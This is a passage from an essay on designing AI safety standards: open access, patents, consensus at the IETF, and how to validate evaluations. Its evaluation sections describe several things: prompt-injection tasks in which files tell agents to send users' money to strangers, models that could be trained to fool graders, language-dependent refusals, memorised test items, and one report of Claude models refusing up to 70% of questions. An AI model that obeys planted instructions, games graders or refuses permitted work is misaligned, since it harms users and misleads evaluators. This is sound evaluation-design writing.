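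In 2018 two campaign groups asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards connected with toy safety and chemicals. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and firms that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the law. The Commission refused, citing the copyright of the standards body CEN. On 5 March 2024 the CJEU annulled the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024). According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the public interest in reading them outweighs the copyright holder's commercial interest. The ruling did not abolish the copyright, as CEN and CENELEC (2024) pointed out.

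ISO and its sister body IEC then sued the Commission over its decision to release some of their standards, arguing that it had failed to consult them and to consider international standards separately (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). In a different case, decided on 21 April 2026, the CJEU extended the principle to ISO methods. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted to check whether filter cigarettes met EU limits on tar and nicotine, but the EU directive refers to ISO measurement methods that the EU had never published in its official journal. The Court held that the foundation must have free access to them. ISO may therefore have to open many more standards, with the EU responsible for the cost, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026).

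But under the ruling, if the ISO methods are accessible, nobody can use a different method to challenge a cigarette's compliance (Baldari, 2026). An AI safety test that a law adopts could gain the same protection. Researchers might show with a better test that a model is dangerous, and the model would still comply with the law. A law that names a test should therefore include a way to replace it and a deadline for reviewing it.

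Access remains narrow in practice. Only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards in early 2026 were harmonised, according to *The end of the “paywall” for standards* by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety. Germany's standards institute, DIN, offered 446 of them free to read online, but not to download or print. That may be enough for a toy maker checking one clause, but developers couldn't use a software test unless they could also copy and run the code.

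Standards bodies that lose sales need other income, and each source has its own risk. Slovenia funds its institute partly from taxes, which leaves the institute dependent on the national budget. The British, French and Spanish bodies earn most of their money from certification and training, but a body that sells certificates has a reason not to make them too hard to get. DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its neutrality and lets ministries and industry associations sponsor free access to standards. If AI developers became the sponsors, they could decide which standards were free to read.

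Free texts were probably a minor advantage for TCP/IP, because most of its readers were engineers. Safety standards also have many readers who don't implement them, such as journalists, researchers and people harmed by a model. The charter should promise free access to every draft, the final text and any code, under a licence that permits copying.

### Patent and licence terms for AI safety

A royalty does more harm to a safety test than to a protocol. In the safety-test game, a firm saves 1 by skipping the test, and a royalty of 1 raises that saving to 2. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must then exceed 8, rather than 4, to deter skipping. The royalty also goes to a company that may be a competitor.

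When an IETF standard makes a security technology mandatory, that technology must have no known patent claims against it or be available under a royalty-free licence. A group can make an exception only for a very good reason, which it must document and win consensus for. Optional technologies in the same standard may carry fees. An AI safety standard could adopt the same rule for watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-generated) and for software that monitors what a model does. Developers could then comply without a rival's permission, and the standard could still include patented watermarks as options.

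The W3C's rule is the better one to copy for patents that participants hold. Large developers own many patents, and the 150-day window gives their lawyers a deadline for finding the ones that matter. A standards body can't bind patent holders who don't take part, but a government can make them an offer before it mandates the standard, while there is still a free alternative. The government should also avoid writing one technique into law. If the law requires only that a detector find the mark reliably, a developer facing a patent claim can switch to another technique.

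Test data needs its own licence terms. Questions that a university collected for research may come with a licence that forbids commercial use, which would bar developers from testing their products with them. Questions copied from textbooks or professional exams may belong to publishers who never agreed to their use. Whoever contributes questions should confirm where they came from and license them for testing by anyone, including companies and regulators. The licence should forbid using the questions to train models, although outsiders will find a breach hard to detect.

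Many tests also rely on a grader, an AI model that scores the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score medical answers. If a standard required such a grader, a competitor would have to send answers from its unreleased models to a rival. The grader's owner could also change the model or withdraw it, and then nobody could compare new scores with old ones. The owner's terms of service might also prevent competitors from using the scores to improve their own models. The fee is a smaller problem, because grading five answers to each of 10,000 questions at one cent an answer costs $500, although the owner could raise the price.

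The standard should instead name a fixed version of a grader that anyone may download and run. The grader's creators should publish how often it agrees with human experts. A developer can train its model to fool a downloadable grader, so human experts should recheck a random sample of answers, drawn after the developer has submitted its model.

### Publish the method and hide the questions

If developers train on the questions in an open test, a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. But if the test is secret, everybody has to trust whoever runs it. In August 2026, smaller labs objected to the American government's private evaluation rules. They were asking to see the rules, which a government can publish while keeping the questions secret.

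The public part should contain everything a developer needs to understand the requirements, including the dangers the test covers, the instructions for writing questions, the number of questions, the grader, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some worked examples. The private part should contain only the questions in current use. Before testing starts, the body can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. This lets it prove later that it didn't swap questions to help or hurt a particular developer.

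Private questions don't stay private for long, because a developer can record any that an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's servers. The evaluator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers may refuse to hand over their most valuable product. If they refuse, the body has to keep replacing questions. If it keeps 2,000 in use and replaces 500 every three months, each question lasts a year and the body has to write 2,000 new ones annually. The budget should cover this continuing expense from the beginning.

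Publishing retired questions lets outsiders see what the test was like and check for memorisation. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 published harmful requests but only 85% of 500 current ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points, so if the two sets are equally hard, the model has probably learned the published requests. The body can check that they are equally hard by testing an older model whose training ended before the retired set was published.

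Some developers will help write the questions, since they know their models best. When a body scores a developer's models, it should leave out the questions that developer's staff wrote. It should also keep a public log of who has seen which question sets. Publishing even retired questions about biological or chemical weapons could help an attacker, so a second government institute should review those instead.

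The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on secret test questions, and a developer that fails a legally binding test might argue that the questions are part of the law and that it has a right to read them. The body would have a better answer if the published method were complete enough for an outsider to write new questions and run the test itself, as the Dutch foundation wanted to do with cigarettes. The body can check this before it adopts the standard by asking two laboratories to write separate sets of questions from the published instructions and test the same model. If their results differ widely, the instructions leave out something a developer would need to know.

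## Reach a decision by rough consensus

After settling its patent terms, a standards body still has to decide what the standard will require, and the people writing it will disagree. In an IETF working group, the chair reads the discussion and judges whether there is rough consensus. AIPREF, the group on signals about AI use of web content, has used this process since January 2025 and has struggled to reach consensus.

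### From charter to appeal

An IETF working group begins with a charter, in which the IETF's steering group sets out what the working group will produce, by when, and what it will not cover. AIPREF's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, calls for a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to web content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. It excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so the chairs can set aside as out of scope the complaint that nobody has to obey the preferences.

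A text starts as an individual draft, which has no official standing. If people want to work on it, the chair asks the mailing list whether the group should adopt it. Once the group adopts a draft, the editors have to write what the group agrees on, even where they disagree. Adoption doesn't commit the group to publishing the draft.

Discussion continues on the open list, where the chair also has to confirm any decision that a meeting seemed to reach. When the text looks finished, the chair issues a last call for objections, which usually lasts two weeks. If the chair finds consensus, the draft goes to an area director, a member of the steering group, who reviews it and opens a second last call to the whole IETF. The other directors then read it. Any of them can enter an objection called a "discuss", which holds up publication until the authors resolve it.

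Anyone who disputes the chair's finding has two months from the decision to start an appeal, which can go as far as the Internet Architecture Board. They may argue that the group ignored their objection or made a technical mistake serious enough to damage the standard. The board can annul a decision and send it back, but it can't write the text itself.

### Why the chair doesn't count heads

The IETF has no members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote, and a company could win any vote by telling more of its staff to join the mailing list. Pete Resnick, then an area director, explained the alternative, rough consensus, in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014), which gives chairs non-binding guidance.

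Resnick advises chairs to ask who can't live with a proposal, instead of who likes it. If someone replies that another design would be neater, the group can treat this as a preference and turn it down with a reason. But if someone objects that the design fails under certain conditions, the group must either change the text or work out what will happen if it doesn't and explain why that is acceptable. If the objector still disagrees after that, the group has reached rough consensus.

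A hundred people for a proposal and five against might not be rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five's objection. Suppose a hundred people support a test of whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and five point out that a model could pass by refusing in English while complying in other languages. If the hundred only repeat that they like the test, the chair cannot declare consensus. If someone shows that the test already covers twelve languages, or the editors add them, the chair can declare it even if the five are still unhappy.

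Resnick also argues that five people for and a hundred against might still be rough consensus. He imagines a handful of experts in a small group choosing a well-known algorithm. One of them prefers his own, which is more elegant and runs especially well on his hardware. The others answer that the existing algorithm works acceptably on his hardware too, and that a new one carries more risk. The chair asks whether the existing algorithm is broken, the objector admits that it isn't, and the chair declares rough consensus. A crowd then joins the mailing list to support the new algorithm, but nobody brings a new reason, so the chair should not change the decision. The 230 people whom the steel makers recruited to block plastic conduit would have achieved nothing under this rule without an argument.

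The drawback is that the chair decides what counts as an answer. The IETF's formal rules for working groups, which Scott Bradner edited in 1998, give numbers a larger role than Resnick does. Under those rules, the group's dominant view prevails, and agreement from 51% of the group is too little for rough consensus, while 99% is more than enough. In July 2026 the IETF had revisions of the rules on its agenda.

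Humming helps a chair find out where the disagreement lies. Participants hum for the option they favour, or against one they can't accept, and the chair listens to how loud each hum is. There is no total to quote afterwards, and humming against an employer's position is less conspicuous than raising a hand. Resnick treats a hum as the start of a discussion, so if the hum for option A is much louder than for B, the chair should next ask what is wrong with A. The chair who declared rough consensus after the hum on video codecs came close to counting votes, although the group had already argued about codecs for more than two years.

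Resnick also warns against trading objections. If two people each drop their objection to the other's feature, both problems remain in the text. OSI ended up with its two incompatible designs in much this way.

### AIPREF's failed last call

AIPREF grew out of a workshop that the Internet Architecture Board held in September 2024 (Nottingham and Krishnan, *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, 2025). Websites were already using robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should skip, to try to keep AI companies out. But sites had to list every company's crawler separately.

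The steering group approved the charter on 7 January 2025 and, according to the IETF's log, wanted finished texts by 31 August. That allowed 236 days, about a fifth of the median time for an IETF document in 2020. Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, who became the working group's chairs, wrote in the IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) that the work was urgent because each AI company had its own practices and policymakers were about to require a technical means of opting out. They were optimistic because publishers and AI vendors both wanted a clearer way to communicate.

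When the group met in Madrid that July, it still planned to submit its drafts in August and wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*. One participant complained that the draft didn't define search or generative AI precisely. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus that month, with two issues left. Paul Keller, one of the draft's two editors, works for Open Future, a European think tank.

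The last call in September failed. Several participants raised fundamental objections, which the chairs admitted in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) they hadn't expected. One was that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". Search engines use AI to process pages even when they show users only links, so a site that refused AI might have disappeared from search results. The chairs compared a preference about AI to one about whether programmers may use Python on a page. On 23 September the area director extended the deadline by a year, to August 2026.

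This objection was sound, and a vote might have passed the draft despite it. But it came very late. Search companies had been in the discussion for months, and somebody had questioned the definition of search in July.

In October the group met in Zürich and began to define its categories by what an AI system produces, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). By November it was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), a machine-written account that the IETF warns may be inaccurate. The minutes of a March 2026 session broadly support this account. In that session, Nottingham told the IETF that the "AI output" category had looked promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism, and that the group had removed many of the contentious terms. The chairs were now trying to finish a minimum version.

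| Draft | Uses a site could allow or refuse | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search | Last call failed |
| October 2025 | Foundation model production, AI output, search | Group dropped "AI output" after criticism |
| April 2026 | AI model training, search | Publishers still wanted a category for AI answers |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search | No consensus when published |

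### What the group couldn't agree on

The group first had to decide which models count as AI. Spam filters also learn from text, and several participants didn't want websites to be able to block that training. At the Toronto meeting, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), one proposed definition of training covered only models designed for or capable of generating content, and another covered AI models in general. Critics of the narrower definition feared that a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to write text. In a poll, the room strongly favoured the broader definition. But the draft that Keller and Thomson published two weeks later covered only models that can generate content. Their September version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), also excludes training for models that perform only other tasks, even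 if they could generate text.

Search was harder to define. According to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), participants at a meeting in March pointed out that all search now runs on AI and only the output differs. The editors therefore defined search by what the user sees, a link to the source and perhaps an excerpt that helps the user judge whether the source is relevant. Summaries don't count. Under the September draft, if a site allows search but refuses AI training, a search engine may still train models on the site's pages, provided it uses those models only for this kind of search. Participants in Toronto voted 75% to 25% to stop requiring verbatim excerpts, so that translations and text read aloud would qualify. They then had to work out when a reworded excerpt becomes a summary.

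The worst dispute was over AI answers. When a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question, it uses the content without training on it. Publishers in Toronto argued that this was replacing ordinary search and taking visitors away from small sites, and that garbled answers ("Frankenstein recipes") hurt their reputations. Another participant replied that authors who publish on the open web can't expect to control what others do with the information.

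People outside the publishing and AI industries also had concerns. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* (digitalmedusa) argues that a broad opt-out could also block the summaries, translations and assistants that readers depend on. Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access because people need it to find, preserve and analyse public information. In Toronto, some participants wanted the draft to list legitimate reasons for ignoring a preference, such as accessibility and academic research, to reassure cautious libraries and universities. Others objected that writing exceptions went beyond the group's charter.

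The "AI use" category in the September draft covers AI answers that draw on pages the user didn't directly provide. The editors left open whether pasting a link counts as providing the page. If it does, anyone can get around a site's refusal by pasting a link. If it doesn't, a site can stop a reader's own assistant from opening a page that the reader can see.

The text was still unfinished at the end of August 2026. The IETF listed the draft on attaching preferences to content as expired in July, and Keller and Thomson were still revising the vocabulary on 19 August. The September version carries a warning, in capitals, that its contents don't reflect consensus.

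### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a signal that the group had not adopted. In an ordinary robots.txt file, a site names a crawler and lists what it may not fetch. The signal, which Kevin Kelley describes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, replaces the crawler's name with a purpose such as AI training, so one entry covers every company that supports it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and credits the group's work.

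Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that Kelley, who works for Anthropic, submitted an individual draft, one of more than 1,000 the IETF receives each year. The draft borrows the group's definition of AI training, which members had nearly agreed on. Cooper, a former IETF chair who has taken part in AIPREF, thinks the signal may become the standard in practice, whatever the group decides. She notes that it has no setting for search, although two of its backers handle almost all web searches.

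The companies thus adopted the part with the most agreement and left out the part publishers most wanted. As an immediate result, the same line in a file will opt a site out of different uses at different companies, which a shared vocabulary is meant to prevent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, the signal at Google will stop its Gemini models from using a site's pages to support their answers, as well as from training on them. OpenAI has promised to honour it only for training.

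The announcement also has an advantage, because crawlers will soon act on the definition of training and expose its flaws faster than another meeting would. The group can still adopt Kelley's draft or merge it with its own. But by the time the IETF's next full meeting opened on 14 November, two weeks after the announcement, anyone who objected to the signal was arguing against something that four of the largest AI companies had promised to deploy.

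### The appeal over post-quantum encryption

The IETF has had as much trouble with a purely technical subject. When a browser connects to a website using TLS, they first agree on a secret key. A large quantum computer could break the older methods of doing this, so in 2024 NIST standardised a new one, ML-KEM, that should resist it. Browsers have mostly used ML-KEM together with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS group asked whether to adopt a draft that would let connections use ML-KEM alone, and then declared consensus to adopt it.

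The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that the group had not reached rough consensus. By his count, about twenty people had supported adoption and seven had opposed it. The opponents argued that ML-KEM is new, and that SIKE, another candidate for the same purpose, was broken on an ordinary computer in 2022 after years of study. They said that keeping the older method adds little overhead, so dropping it would be a risk for almost no gain.

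Supporters replied that some buyers, including those who follow the National Security Agency's rules for government systems, want ML-KEM alone, and that one method is simpler to build and check than two. The draft would leave the combined methods available and would not recommend ML-KEM alone for general use. The area director sided with the chairs, and Bernstein appealed to the steering group. The adoption stood, but the last call that began in November 2025 drew many more objections, and the chairs held another last call on a revised text in February 2026.

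Under Resnick's test, a count of twenty to seven does not establish rough consensus. Someone has to explain why users should give up a safeguard that adds little overhead. Supporters answered that nobody has to give it up. That is a good answer if publishing an option is harmless, but opponents think people will use a published option, partly because the IETF's name is on it. No experiment can show which side is right, because they disagree about how much risk the IETF should be seen to accept. I would not read too much into the adoption decision, since adoption only starts the work. Publication is a harder decision, because the original objection remains.

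### When the method works

Rough consensus works best when participants want the same result, as the firms in the protocol game do. AIPREF's participants all wanted a machine-readable signal, but they disagreed about what publishers should be able to refuse, because the answer affects who gets readers and advertising money.

Rough consensus also requires that objections have technical answers. A group can run crawlers on a file to see whether they misread it, but it can't settle that way whether a publisher deserves a say over AI summaries. An AI safety group will face both kinds of question. It can check a claim that a test gives different scores in two laboratories by running the test in both, but it can't determine by testing how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. A legislature or regulator should set that level and leave the group to work out how to measure the risk.

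People also need time to take part. AIPREF held meetings in Bangkok, Brussels, London, Madrid, Zürich, Montreal and Toronto in about thirteen months. Participants could join many of them remotely, but a large company can pay someone to follow every session and a small publisher usually can't. Nottingham complained in March 2026 that the group made progress at its meetings and then little between them. The group is supposed to make its decisions on the mailing list, but if most progress happens at meetings, people who can't attend have little real say. If a body writing AI safety standards funds seats for critics, it should also pay for their work between meetings.

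### AI-written contributions

Language models have made it easier to participate. With their help, an engineer who writes poor English can explain an objection clearly, but someone who knows nothing about the subject can also produce a page that looks expert.

Rough consensus is much more vulnerable to fake objections than to fake support, because the group has to consider every objection, while a hundred messages of support add nothing to one good argument. If it takes fifteen minutes to read and answer an objection, twenty a week take five hours, which a few volunteers can manage. Two hundred take fifty hours, and the volunteers will start to skip some, perhaps including an important one.

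An open mailing list is an easy target for machine-written text. The IETF has about 50,000 email addresses across its mailing lists and attendance records, and 44% of its community has never taken part in a meeting, so chairs are often dealing with strangers. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, a non-binding 2026 draft by Stephen Farrell and Chong Feng, sets out the competing views on such text. Some participants want to keep it out altogether, while others value the help, according to *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion*, a 2026 post from APNIC, which allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Over about two years, opinion has moved from a strong presumption against machine-written text towards accepting careful use. APNIC's post favours disclosure, so that readers can decide whether to read it. In July 2026 the IETF appointed a new moderation team, and at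 the meeting later that month one research group heard a talk on measuring how many drafts AI had written.

Disclosure helps with honest contributors, but a person flooding the list won't disclose anything. A ban has the same weakness, and it would hurt people who write in a second language. I think rules about what an objection must contain would work better, whoever or whatever wrote it. The rules could require the objector to name the passage, describe what goes wrong, and answer follow-up questions within a week. The chair could merge duplicates into one numbered issue and answer it once. The group could then deal with two hundred copies of one complaint in fifteen minutes, plus sorting time.

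Such rules could shut out people who know about a harm but can't point to the faulty clause, such as a patient misled by a medical chatbot. The group should assign someone to turn their accounts into specific objections. A model could help sort and summarize objections, but a person should check its work, because leaving an objection out of a summary has the same effect as the chair ignoring it.

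### Signs of false consensus and bad-faith blocking

A chair may be declaring consensus too early if they announce the number of supporters without answering the main objection. Deadline pressure is another warning sign. AIPREF's chairs opened their last call weeks after the original date for finished texts, while participants still disagreed about what "search" meant. It is also a bad sign if the companies that would have to implement the text have said little, if a decision that was popular at a meeting was never discussed on the mailing list, or if an objection was dropped only because the objector gave up.

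Someone blocking in bad faith can't say which words are wrong or what harm they would do, won't name a change that would resolve the objection, and finds a new problem each time the group fixes the last one. Several new accounts may make the same point in similar language. The objector's employer may also be shipping a rival design, but that proves little by itself, since a company can object honestly and still need a product.

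Somebody who keeps repeating an objection may be right that nobody has answered it. The chair can check by writing the objection in one sentence, asking the objector to correct the wording, and posting it to the mailing list with the group's answer underneath. If nobody can write the answer, it is too early to declare consensus. If the objector rejects every version of the sentence and won't supply one, the chair can reasonably move on, and anyone who appeals can cite the exchange.

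## Test the draft before approving it

A working group can reach rough consensus on a document that outsiders couldn't implement. Internet engineers check for this by asking two teams to write programs from the document alone, then connecting the programs. Where the programs fail to work together, either one team has made a mistake or the document is unclear or incomplete.

Suppose two teams write programs from a draft format for AI incident reports, with fields for the date of the accident and the number of people harmed. One team's program writes 3 April as 03/04, and the other's reads it as 4 March. Both followed the draft, which specified only "the date", so the editors add the order of day and month. Then the first team leaves the second field empty because nobody knows the number yet, and the other team's program records zero, so the editors add a code for "unknown". The editors shouldn't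 be on either team, because they would fill gaps like these from memory without noticing. The teams shouldn't share code either, because two programs built on one library would make the same guesses and exchange reports without exposing the gaps.

A successful connection shows that the text is complete enough to build from. It doesn't show that the format asks for the right information.

### What the IETF and the W3C require

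IETF standards have two levels, Proposed Standard and Internet Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires an Internet Standard to have at least two independent implementations that work together and are widely and successfully used. The text must have no known errors that would make a new implementation fail, and no unused features that add a lot of complexity. If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two implementers must have gone through the licensing process separately.

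Most IETF standards never face this test because, as Housley and colleagues acknowledged, the vast majority stay at the lower level, which usually requires no implementation. Housley and colleagues also dropped an older demand for a written report on how the implementations worked together, reasoning that widespread use was evidence enough. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft meant to replace these rules, keeps the same requirements, though the steering group may ask for working code before it approves changes to core protocols. That draft was in last call in its working group in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. Writing running code at the IETF is therefore mostly a habit of people who intend to build what they specify.

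The W3C asks for evidence earlier. Before a text can become a Recommendation, the working group has to show adequate implementation experience, and groups usually look for two independent implementations of every feature. They publish an implementation report showing which browsers pass each test in a shared suite. If one browser fails a test that the others pass, it probably has a bug, but if the browsers split evenly, the text is probably unclear.

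An AI safety body should test its drafts before approving them, as the W3C does. The IETF can publish first because vendors will discover the remaining errors when their products don't connect. Nothing similar happens after a safety test is published.

### A bad safety test still gives a score

When two programs can't connect, their users notice at once and complain, but a faulty safety test produces a score that looks like any other. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer. A low score may mean that the model can't do it, but it may also mean that a tool was broken, the instructions confused the model, or the grader rejected successful attacks.

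When OpenAI (2025) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, the models sometimes resisted harmful requests translated into languages with little written material. OpenAI attributed this to poor understanding of the languages. A later model that understood the requests might comply with them, and the earlier good score would not have predicted this.

The nearest equivalent to connecting two programs is to have several teams run the written test on the same model without consulting each other, then compare their scores.

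### Three teams, one model

Suppose a draft describes 100 tasks in which a model tries to steal a file from a simulated computer, and teams must report the share it completes. Team A reports 12%, Team B 14% and Team C 31%.

Team B used the same settings as A with a different prompt. The model's behavior varies between runs, so A could easily get 14% by rerunning its own test. A gap of 19 points needs another explanation, which the teams can find by changing A's settings to C's one at a time.

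| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Team A's own: one attempt per task | 12% |
| Count a task as completed if any of five attempts works | 21% |
| Also give credit for entering the computer without taking the file | 27% |
| Also add a programming tool and C's longer prompt | 31% |

The first change accounts for almost half of the gap. Suppose the model always completes 8 of the tasks and completes each of another 20 one time in five. With one attempt at each task, its expected score is 8 + 20 × 0.2 = 12. With five attempts, its chance of completing each of those 20 tasks at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, so its expected score is about 8 + 13 = 21. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, because a lenient grader has more chances to give credit when there are five attempts. The teams should therefore try more than one order.

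If the pass mark is "below 20%", the model passes with A's settings and fails with C's. This can happen without anyone cheating, but once a failed test delays a release, a developer will choose A's settings and can truthfully say that it followed the standard.

The comparison can't show which team was right. A real attacker can try again after a failure, which favours C's five attempts and may justify more. Whether entering the computer is already dangerous depends on the harm the test is meant to detect. The group has to decide both questions, write the answers into the draft and ask the teams to run the test again. I would approve the draft only when different teams' scores vary about as little as one team's repeated scores do. The teams should show this on at least three models of different ability, because a test can give steady results for a weak model and erratic ones for a strong one.

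### What joint testing has found

Government AI institutes have done the most work of this kind. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), ran three rounds of joint testing between November 2024 and July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial on a single model to begin working out good practice, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

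The third round tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a harmful instruction, such as sending the user's money to a stranger. People at the institutes labelled each run, and two other models judged the same runs.

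In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one judge differed from the human label on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In some runs an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished the task. The judges were usually more lenient than the people, though both were stricter in Chinese.

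Disagreement of this size can change a result. The better agent behaved safely on about 46% of tasks, according to the human labels. If a judge disagreed with those labels on 25% of tasks and was more lenient each time, the measured rate would be about 71%.

The people sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts. A standard can do this by printing the borderline cases with the correct label for each, so every team can check its grader against them.

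In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models ten times on each exercise in two sets of hacking exercises. They changed one setting at a time. Some results go against my example. Changing the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did removing a tool, perhaps because the remaining tools could do much the same work. Doubling the amount of text a model could process brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the models' choices hurt one model's performance but not the other's.

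But the number of attempts could matter a great deal. On the easier set of 79 exercises, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. A rule that counts an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would record all of these as solved. The average success rate became more certain over the first five attempts and changed little after that. This evidence covers only two models and two tests, so a draft should still specify prompts and tools, but I would have the editors work on attempts and grading first.

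In the network's third round, Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks itself, and the cybersecurity teams matched their set-ups before they varied anything. This is a good way to learn which settings matter, but it hides gaps in a written draft that two teams building separately from the text would expose. A standards body testing a draft should keep the teams apart for the first round and let them share code only afterwards.

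OpenAI and Anthropic used a different design in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment but found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for made-up answers, Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions.

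The companies weren't repeating each other's tests, so the exchange is little evidence of whether two teams running the same test would agree, but it did expose a bad grader. OpenAI tried to get past the models' safeguards with 60 forbidden questions, each in about twenty disguised versions. Claude scored slightly below o3. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. The grader passed a blunt refusal but failed an answer that explained only lawful ways to choose tenants. OpenAI had reason to look closely because a rival's models were involved and both companies were publishing. A developer grading itself in private has less reason to look for errors that favour it.

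In 2026 the institutes' network met in Seoul, and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members had finished their first guide and would next give particular attention to agents. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests graded by software. Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving the model, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary because of how a provider batches requests.

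Recording settings is enough for a research report, because readers can see why two scores differ, but a standard with a pass mark has to fix them. The prompt is the hard one to fix. NAAIMES points out that a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so a fixed prompt could make a dangerous model look weak. The standard can instead fix the procedure for adapting the prompt. Teams would adjust it on one set of tasks and take the score from another, unseen set. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for scoring as a starting point. In my example that leaves about 25 tasks, and chance alone could move a score near 31% by 9 points in either direction, so the test would need several hundred tasks.

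### Fixed tests wear out

A test that passes all these checks will still go out of date. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, requires a model to make 500 repairs to real open-source software without seeing the tests used to check them. Developers widely used it to show progress, but on 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked others to stop too.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems with the benchmark. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 tries, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many rejected correct repairs, for example because a hidden test looked for a function by a name that the task never mentioned. Second, every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem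 for some tasks, so each had seen part of the test in training.

The flaws had been there since 2024 but mattered more as models improved. About 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that couldn't solve any of those would have scored at most 84%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, and so close to that limit, a higher score was more likely to come from memorized solutions than from better programming.

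OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which soon had the same trouble. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because they are too strict and others because they accept incomplete repairs. The company withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

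Both audits concerned programming, where an overly strict grader makes a developer's model look worse and the developer wants to find the error. On a dangerous-capability test, the same error makes the model look safer, so an outside team has to do the audit. It should examine a random sample of passes as well as failures. Memorised questions make a model look more dangerous on a capability test, which is the safer mistake, but better behaved on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

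Requiring reviews doesn't ensure that they happen. The IETF's 1996 rules called for regular reviews of standards that had stayed at a lower level for two years, but nobody carried them out. Housley and colleagues dropped the requirement after seeing no harm from the missed reviews. The IETF could skip the reviews because protocols still work after people have seen them. A safety test can become less useful once people have seen it, so I would make each version expire automatically, as an IETF draft does after six months without an update.

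A workable rule would have each set of questions expire after six months and each written method after a year. Results from an expired version would stop counting, but the developer would still have to test. The body should start replacing the questions sooner if an audit finds that more than 5% of a random sample are faulty, or if the best model scores above 60%. If scores then rose by about 7 points a month, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro, the body would have just under three months before they reached 80%. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the body should adjust them after a year or two of results.

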